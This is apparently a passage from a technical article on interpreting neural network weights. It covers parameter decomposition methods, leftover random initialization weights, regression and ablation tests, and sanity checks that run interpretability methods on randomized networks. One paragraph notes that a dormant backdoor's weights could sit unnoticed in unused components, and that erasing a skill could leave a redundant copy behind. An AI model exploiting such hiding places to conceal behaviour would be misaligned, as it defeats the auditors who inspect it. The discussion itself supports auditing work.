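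The subcomponents also have to add up to the original weights. The method enforces this with a faithfulness loss, which is the squared difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents, averaged over all the weights. This loss counts errors in every weight equally, whether or not the weight has any effect.

In the earlier two-by-two example, W has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) and is the sum of a learned part A and a random part B. B has no effect on inputs of the form (t, t), so A alone reproduces the outputs. But leaving out B would give a faithfulness loss of 1, because B's squared entries add up to 4 and there are four weights. The method therefore needs a second subcomponent for B, with an importance of zero. In a wide matrix with residue in thousands of directions, it would need thousands of subcomponents that don't affect the outputs.

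Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues changed this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which introduces adversarial parameter decomposition. They give each matrix a leftover component,

Δ = W − (sum of the subcomponents),

so the total is always exactly W. They define Δ as causally unimportant, and training has to make this true. An adversary repeatedly looks for the partial removals of Δ and of unimportant subcomponents that change the output most, and training penalizes the change. Because Δ can have any rank and so could hide complicated computations, a further penalty keeps its entries small.

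That penalty can mix residue into learned components. Suppose a decomposition of the two-by-two example is limited to one subcomponent and Δ. A subcomponent with the rows 2(1 + a, 1 − a) and (1 + a, 1 − a) gives the right outputs on inputs (t, t) for any a. When a = 0, the subcomponent is A and the squared entries of Δ sum to 4. When a = 0.2, the sum is 3.6, the lowest possible value. The penalty therefore favours a subcomponent that appears to rely more on the first input, although nothing in the task distinguishes the two inputs.

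### What the published numbers show

In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 were important at a typical position in the text.

| What remains in the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 |
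| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 |
| The same, with unimportant subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 |
| At each position, only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| At each position, only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The loss of 2.72 shows that the model hardly needs Δ on this text, but not that it can do without the other 28,940 subcomponents, because they were all still present. Although the rise from 2.71 to 2.72 is small, stopping pretraining at about 82% of its compute would raise the loss by the same amount.

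The count of dead subcomponents also does not mean that three quarters of the weights are unused, because the researchers chose the total number of subcomponents and recommend allowing more than the model needs. Doubling that total would probably leave many more dead subcomponents without changing the model.

In the second layer, only 848 subcomponents are alive. The layer's six matrices have a maximum combined rank of 4,608. If they have full rank, as trained matrices usually do, the live subcomponents can account for at most 18% of that rank, and the rest must come from dead subcomponents and Δ. Rank doesn't measure size, so this remainder could be a large or small share of the squared norm.

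The query and key matrices are 768 × 768, but Bushnaq and colleagues allowed each only 512 rank-one subcomponents. If such a matrix has full rank, its subcomponents can't add up to all of it, and the remainder, Δ, has a rank of at least 256.

Even so, most of any surviving residue is probably in the subcomponents. The model trained for 100,000 steps with the settings of the earlier cosine-schedule example, so weight decay alone would have left about 19% of each initial weight. If the initial weights had a typical size of 0.02, a common choice, the mean square of what survived would be about 0.000014. The mean square of Δ's entries was 0.0000024, about a sixth of that. Δ is therefore too small to contain most of what survived, unless later updates cancelled most of the initial weights.

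A subcomponent counted as "dead" can also still matter on rare inputs, because one that is fully important on only one token in two million has an average importance below the threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a sharp gap typically separates live and dead subcomponents, which makes it unlikely that many lie just below the threshold, but some of the dead ones could still hold rare knowledge.

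The adversary provides a stricter test by searching for removals that harm the output. If the subcomponents labelled unimportant were all inert, removing any combination of them would leave the output unchanged. Instead, the output's divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and 40.2 nats after 320, so they can't all be inert. This doesn't establish that the dead subcomponents have an effect, because the adversary may have used ones that are unimportant at one position but important elsewhere.

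Interference could produce much of this sensitivity. If 10,000 idle circuits each raise or lower an output by 0.001, independently and at random, their effects mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1 in size. If an adversary removes only the circuits that lower the output, the rest add up to about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore consider complete robustness too strict a requirement, but they also say their decomposition is less robust than they would like.

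### Tying components to activations or chosen data

Another group of methods does not require the components to account for every weight. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone do not determine which components a model uses. They link each component to a feature of the activations and train the components to reproduce Wx for activations x from a sample of text. In the two-by-two example, leaving out B would add no error by this measure.

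Cao and colleagues compared this method with adversarial decomposition on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four passages in which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | Components tied to activations | Adversarial decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
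| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57% | 22% |

The comparison may be unfair to the adversarial method, because Bushnaq and colleagues say that the strength of its importance penalty often needs tuning for each model, and Cao and colleagues started from the same value for all three. Cao and colleagues also added the sum-to-weights requirement to a related method based on transcoders, and this generally made the results worse. The need to fit inert weights could explain this, but so could a poor balance between the training goals.

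*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) keeps Δ but gives it a larger role. The method explains only how a model processes chosen inputs, and Δ holds everything else. During training, an adversary removes parts of Δ on the chosen inputs, while Δ stays intact on general text. For code in the web styling language CSS, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 subcomponents in Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, with about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition.

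A decomposition needs to be trained on general text because one trained on narrow data is arbitrary outside that data. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained the earlier method on only the second of a toy network's five input features, it recovered the weights for that feature but put arbitrary numbers in the weights for the other four. It also produced many dead components with nonzero weights, and researchers who inspected them would be studying by-products of the decomposition.

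Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, found a related problem when decomposing GPT-2 small on two sentences about athletes. When the data use only a small part of the model, training the decomposition can write new computations into the unused components. Requiring the components to sum to the original weights does not prevent this, because one component can gain a matrix that another loses. To address the problem, they replace only some layers at a time, so that each replacement has to work alongside original layers.

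None of these methods removes interference. Multiplying subcomponents from different layers also gives virtual weights, and Turner and colleagues expect these to contain the same kind of unwanted connections.

### Unused on the training data or on every input

Researchers who favour interpreting weights can reply that accounting for every weight is an advantage, because a component unused on the training data may still act on other inputs. If a model has a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the sample, the weights behind it must still be in the dead subcomponents or Δ. A method that only reproduces outputs on sampled activations could omit them.

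The reply holds for most leftover weights in a transformer. The architecture makes few components inert, and inputs may still reach directions that training never used, as with the embeddings of untrained tokens. A network can also depend on random weights, as Zhong and Andreas's frozen transformers do.

Leftover components can contain mechanisms that work on the data. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small transformer to copy a token in two separate attention layers, either of which was sufficient. Their decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved and left the redundant ones in Δ. They also found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Deleting only the identified subcomponents to erase a skill could therefore leave a working copy behind.

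But the reply justifies only keeping the leftover weights, not interpreting them. A dormant backdoor, a redundant mechanism, initialization residue and optimizer noise can all have a measured importance of zero, because importance is estimated from the same limited data. Requiring the pieces to add up to W ensures that the backdoor's weights are included, but it does not separate them from the random numbers around them.

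## How to test which parts are learned, inert or random

Sorting a weight matrix W into learned, random and inert parts takes more than one test, because where a part came from and whether it has any effect are separate questions. Comparing W with its initial values helps show where its parts came from, and deleting or replacing parts of W helps show whether they have an effect. Running an interpretability method on a randomized network tests the method rather than W.

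### Regressing the final weights on the initial ones

This test needs W, the initial matrix W₀ from the step-0 checkpoint, and the predicted cumulative weight decay C. The multiple of W₀ that best fits W is

c = (sum of all W₀ᵢⱼWᵢⱼ) / (sum of all W₀ᵢⱼ²).

If c is close to C, the initial random weights have probably survived, apart from decay. If c is lower, the updates cancelled part of them, and if it is higher, the updates reinforced them or C is wrong. W − cW₀ estimates everything training added, including optimizer noise.

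Because c is an average, as in the PathFinder example, it is worth computing separately for strong and faint input directions. Under gradient descent, c should equal C in directions in which no input had any component.

Chance also makes c vary around zero by about ‖W‖/(n‖W₀‖) even when an n × n matrix W is unrelated to W₀. For n = 768 and a trained norm five times the initial one, that is 0.0065, so a surviving share of 1% would be hard to detect in one matrix. For a single input direction the variation is √n times larger, or about 0.18, so it is better to group many directions.

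Pythia is the most convenient public family for this test. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) lists 16 models in eight sizes, each trained for 143,000 steps with a step-0 checkpoint. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports 154 checkpoints per run, including steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, so you can also track how c falls during training.

A file labelled "step 0" may not contain the weights that training started from. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found this problem in three 160-million-parameter models from PolyPythias, a set of Pythia models trained with different random seeds. The random weights in their step-1 files differ from those in their step-0 files and exactly match the original Pythia-160M's. Regressing trained weights on the step-0 files would give a coefficient near zero and wrongly suggest that training had erased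 the initial random weights. Comparing the step-0 and step-1 files reveals the error, because the first optimizer step has a learning rate of zero and should leave the weights unchanged. The comparison should use only the 50 of the model's 148 parameter arrays that start out random, because the other 98 start at the same fixed values in every model.

It's safer to measure C than to calculate it from published settings. In Pythia, C is the ratio of the final to the initial length of the embedding table's unused padding rows. Measurements of these rows showed that two versions of the training software used different learning-rate schedules, with totals about 6% apart. On the older schedule, which fell from a peak of 0.0006 to a minimum of 0.00006, about 1% of each initial weight would survive with the usual weight decay of 0.1. This estimate can be checked directly against the padding rows.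 The measured value applies only to matrices with the same decay setting as the embedding table.

Without a step-0 checkpoint, one can sometimes regenerate W₀ from the published code and random seed, then check that its embedding rows point in the same directions as the untouched rows of the trained model, as they should. A fresh draw from the same distribution can't replace W₀, because regressing W on it will give a coefficient near zero whatever W contains. It can still be used to compare the general behaviour of trained and untrained networks, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) does for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with random weights of standard deviation 0.02. One can also regress on the earliest available checkpoint, but it already mixes the initial draw with early learning.

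### Deleting the part that acts on faint inputs

The second test needs the layer's weight matrix W, a sample of ordinary inputs and a sample of unusual ones. One records the vectors x that enter the layer on the ordinary inputs, averages xxᵀ, and finds the eigenvectors of the average. The mean of x should not be subtracted first, because it also passes through W. One then replaces W with W − WP, where P is the projection onto the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, and measures the change in loss on both samples.

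If deleting the faint directions changes the loss on ordinary data, they matter despite their low power. If the loss changes only on unusual data, inputs can reach those directions but rarely do. If it changes on neither, the deleted part may be inert, though testing a sample of inputs can't prove that.

The unusual sample should be as varied as possible and include other languages, code, rare tokens and random strings. A stronger test is to search for inputs that maximize the length of WPx, since this targets the deleted part directly.

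Ranking each direction v by its typical input size times ‖Wv‖ is better than ranking by input power alone, because large weights can amplify a faint input. The test doesn't show where a part came from, because a learned detector for a rare language and a leftover random row could both have no effect on ordinary text and some effect on unusual text.

### Replacing a suspected random part

The third test starts with a component R of W that looks random, perhaps one found by the regression. One runs the network with R deleted, with R's output fixed at its average over the data, and with R replaced by a fresh random draw R′ of the same size. R′ should act on the same input directions as R, because a draw spread over all directions would add noise to strong inputs that R barely affected. Several draws are necessary, since a single draw may do unusually little or unusually great damage.

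| Deleting R | Fixing R's output at its average | Fresh draw | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | R has little effect on these inputs |
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | R mainly supplies a constant |
| Harmful | Harmful | More harmful | Later layers use R's signal, or are sensitive to any change |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | Later layers need activity of this size, but not these particular numbers |
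| Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Later layers ignore R's output but not the new noise |

Comparing the harm from deleting R with the harm from adding noise can separate the two explanations in the third row. For small changes, the harm from the noise is roughly the extra harm of replacing R with a fresh draw instead of deleting it. If deleting R does much more harm than the noise, later layers have adapted to R's particular values. If the two harms are about equal, the layers are probably just sensitive to disturbance.

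Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, ran a related test on whole layers of trained image classifiers. They replaced a layer's trained weights with either its own initial weights or new random ones, without retraining. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, putting new random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to chance. But restoring the initial weights of any layer except the first reduced accuracy only slightly. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict whether the layer could be reset.

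In residual networks, by contrast, blocks that tolerated being reset to their initial weights also tolerated new random weights, probably because the residual connection carries most of the signal past them. In a 152-layer network, resetting one such block to its initial weights raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. Resetting all of them at once raised the error much more. Components can compensate for one another, so testing them one at a time does not show that they can all be reset together.

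### An illustration with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the first three tests work together. Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, and weight decay should have left a fraction C = 0.2 of each initial weight.

- W₀ has the rows (1, 2, −1) and (−1, 1, 2).
- W has the rows (2.2, 0.4, −0.2) and (1.8, 0.2, 0.4).

A later neuron computes 2.5(y₁ − y₂) from the layer's outputs to reproduce x₁. Another neuron reads y₁ + y₂. In ordinary data, x₁ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, x₂ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and x₃ is always 0. In unusual data, x₃ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The inputs vary independently.

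For the regression, the products of matching entries sum to 2.4 and the squared entries of W₀ sum to 12, so c = 0.2, as predicted. Regressing each column separately also gives 0.2. Subtracting 0.2W₀ leaves (2, 0, 0) in both rows, so training added only to the first column.

In the deletion test, the inputs have mean squares of 5, 0.01 and 0, so the second and third columns act on the faint directions. With W intact, the later neuron outputs x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.5x₃. Its mean squared error is 0.0025 on ordinary data and about 2.25 on unusual data. Deleting the two columns lowers both errors to zero. The third column is therefore not inert, but it affects this neuron only by causing errors when x₃ is active.

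The replacement test is applied to R = 0.2W₀, everything the regression identified as leftover. On ordinary data, deleting R raises the error from 0.0025 to 5. Fixing R's output at its average gives an error of 1, and replacing R with fresh random draws of the same column lengths gives about 7.5 on average. The noise added by the new draws accounts for about 2.5 of that error, half the harm of deletion, which suggests that the later neuron depends on R's particular values. The gap between the harm from deletion and the harm from noise would usually be much larger in a wide layer, where a random vector overlaps less with the direction the neuron responds to.

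The regression correctly labels 0.2 and −0.2 in the first column as leftover random numbers, and the replacement test correctly shows that the network depends on them. The learned weights, 2 and 2, cancel in y₁ − y₂, so the later neuron receives x₁ only through the leftover weights, and training fitted the factor 2.5 to them. Deleting everything labelled random would therefore break this neuron, while deleting only the second and third columns would improve it.

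### Running the interpretability method on a randomized network

The fourth test is to run an interpretability method in full on the trained network and on one or more randomized copies of it, then compare the results. If the method does as well on the copies, its success on the trained network is not evidence that it has found something learned.

The test comes from research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argues that these maps should change when the network's parameters change. The gradient of a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on it depends entirely on the weights. The researchers randomized all the weights, either at once or progressively, and also randomized individual layers separately. Some maps still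 looked plausible afterwards.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's result depends on the data. It trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit in images containing both, so a correct map had to highlight the object that its network was trained to identify. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this version, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. A method may therefore fail the test because the images are too simple to distinguish good maps from bad ones.

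Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the step-0 checkpoint
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
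- the same, but with the trained embedding and output tables kept
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding

For 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other text activated it too. In the larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random networks, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. The autoencoders' reconstruction accuracy was also often similar for trained and random networks.

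One reason may be that random layers preserve structure in their input. If an activation is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries, then Wx = (WD)z is still a combination of a few directions. An autoencoder can recover these directions even if W is random. Features from the random networks were also easy to explain because they mostly responded to single tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers".

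The measure that separated the networks was the entropy of the tokens that activated a feature, which is low if the feature responds to only one or two different tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the randomized ones. Entropy isn't enough by itself, since it was also high in the control, where explanations failed. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and also had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't show that autoencoders find something learned in trained models, but not that autoencoders find nothing learned there.

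The randomized copy should match the trained network's weight sizes. On several measures, the copies with matched variance resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 checkpoints did, so comparing against step 0 can make a method look better than it is. It also helps to use several copies. If k of N copies score at least as high as the trained network, the usual p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 copies.

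*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) says that beating a fully random network is a low bar. It also suggests comparing results against a network with one block randomized, randomly rotated activations, or a partly trained checkpoint, since each rules out a different alternative explanation. Randomizing one block, for example, tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned.

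### Stronger controls from 2026

Repeating the analysis with different seeds can reveal differences that don't show up in explanation scores. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in about 75% of the other runs. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2 also got high explanation scores, but their features did not recur. If a single feature fails to recur, that is weaker evidence that it wasn't learned, because the trained model's unstable features still spanned similar subspaces in every run.

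Another control randomizes the interpretability tool and keeps the trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of autoencoders at random values, or kept the feature directions close to their random starting points. The best of these scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder learned the right features. The results can't show whether the network's own weights are random, since the network was trained in every case.

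The same control can limit what a positive result means. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) detected fine-tuning through changes in autoencoder features, 15.9 standard deviations from the variation between seeds. Using a set of random directions instead gave 16.4, so the fine-tuning signal, though real, wasn't evidence about the autoencoder's features.

Some measures do distinguish trained autoencoders from random or untrained ones. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), features from a trained autoencoder detected 58 clinical attributes, compared with 19 for a random dictionary of the same size. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that scores based on matching features to known concepts separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. However, one measure of similarity between representations ranked an untrained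 autoencoder higher than a trained one.

Features in random models can also pass tests that don't use autoencoders. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features directly in a model's activation dimensions. Its average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random versions of them. None of 175 features passed its threshold in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in the random version of Mistral. The paper used only one random draw per model, so that small number could easily change with another draw.

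One can also test methods that read weights directly by changing the weights without changing the function. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) asked the language model Claude to identify a network's task from its weights. It reordered the hidden neurons and checked on 4,096 random inputs that the outputs stayed the same. A faithful reading should also stay the same after reordering, and this test was easy for Claude. The prompt always allowed the answer that the weights were untrained, so naming a task for a random network counted as an error.

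A harder version of this test would change only weights known to be inert. In a transformer with LayerNorm, for example, it could change the part of each matrix that writes to the residual stream's mean direction. If a method's explanation then changes, the explanation depends on weights that do nothing.
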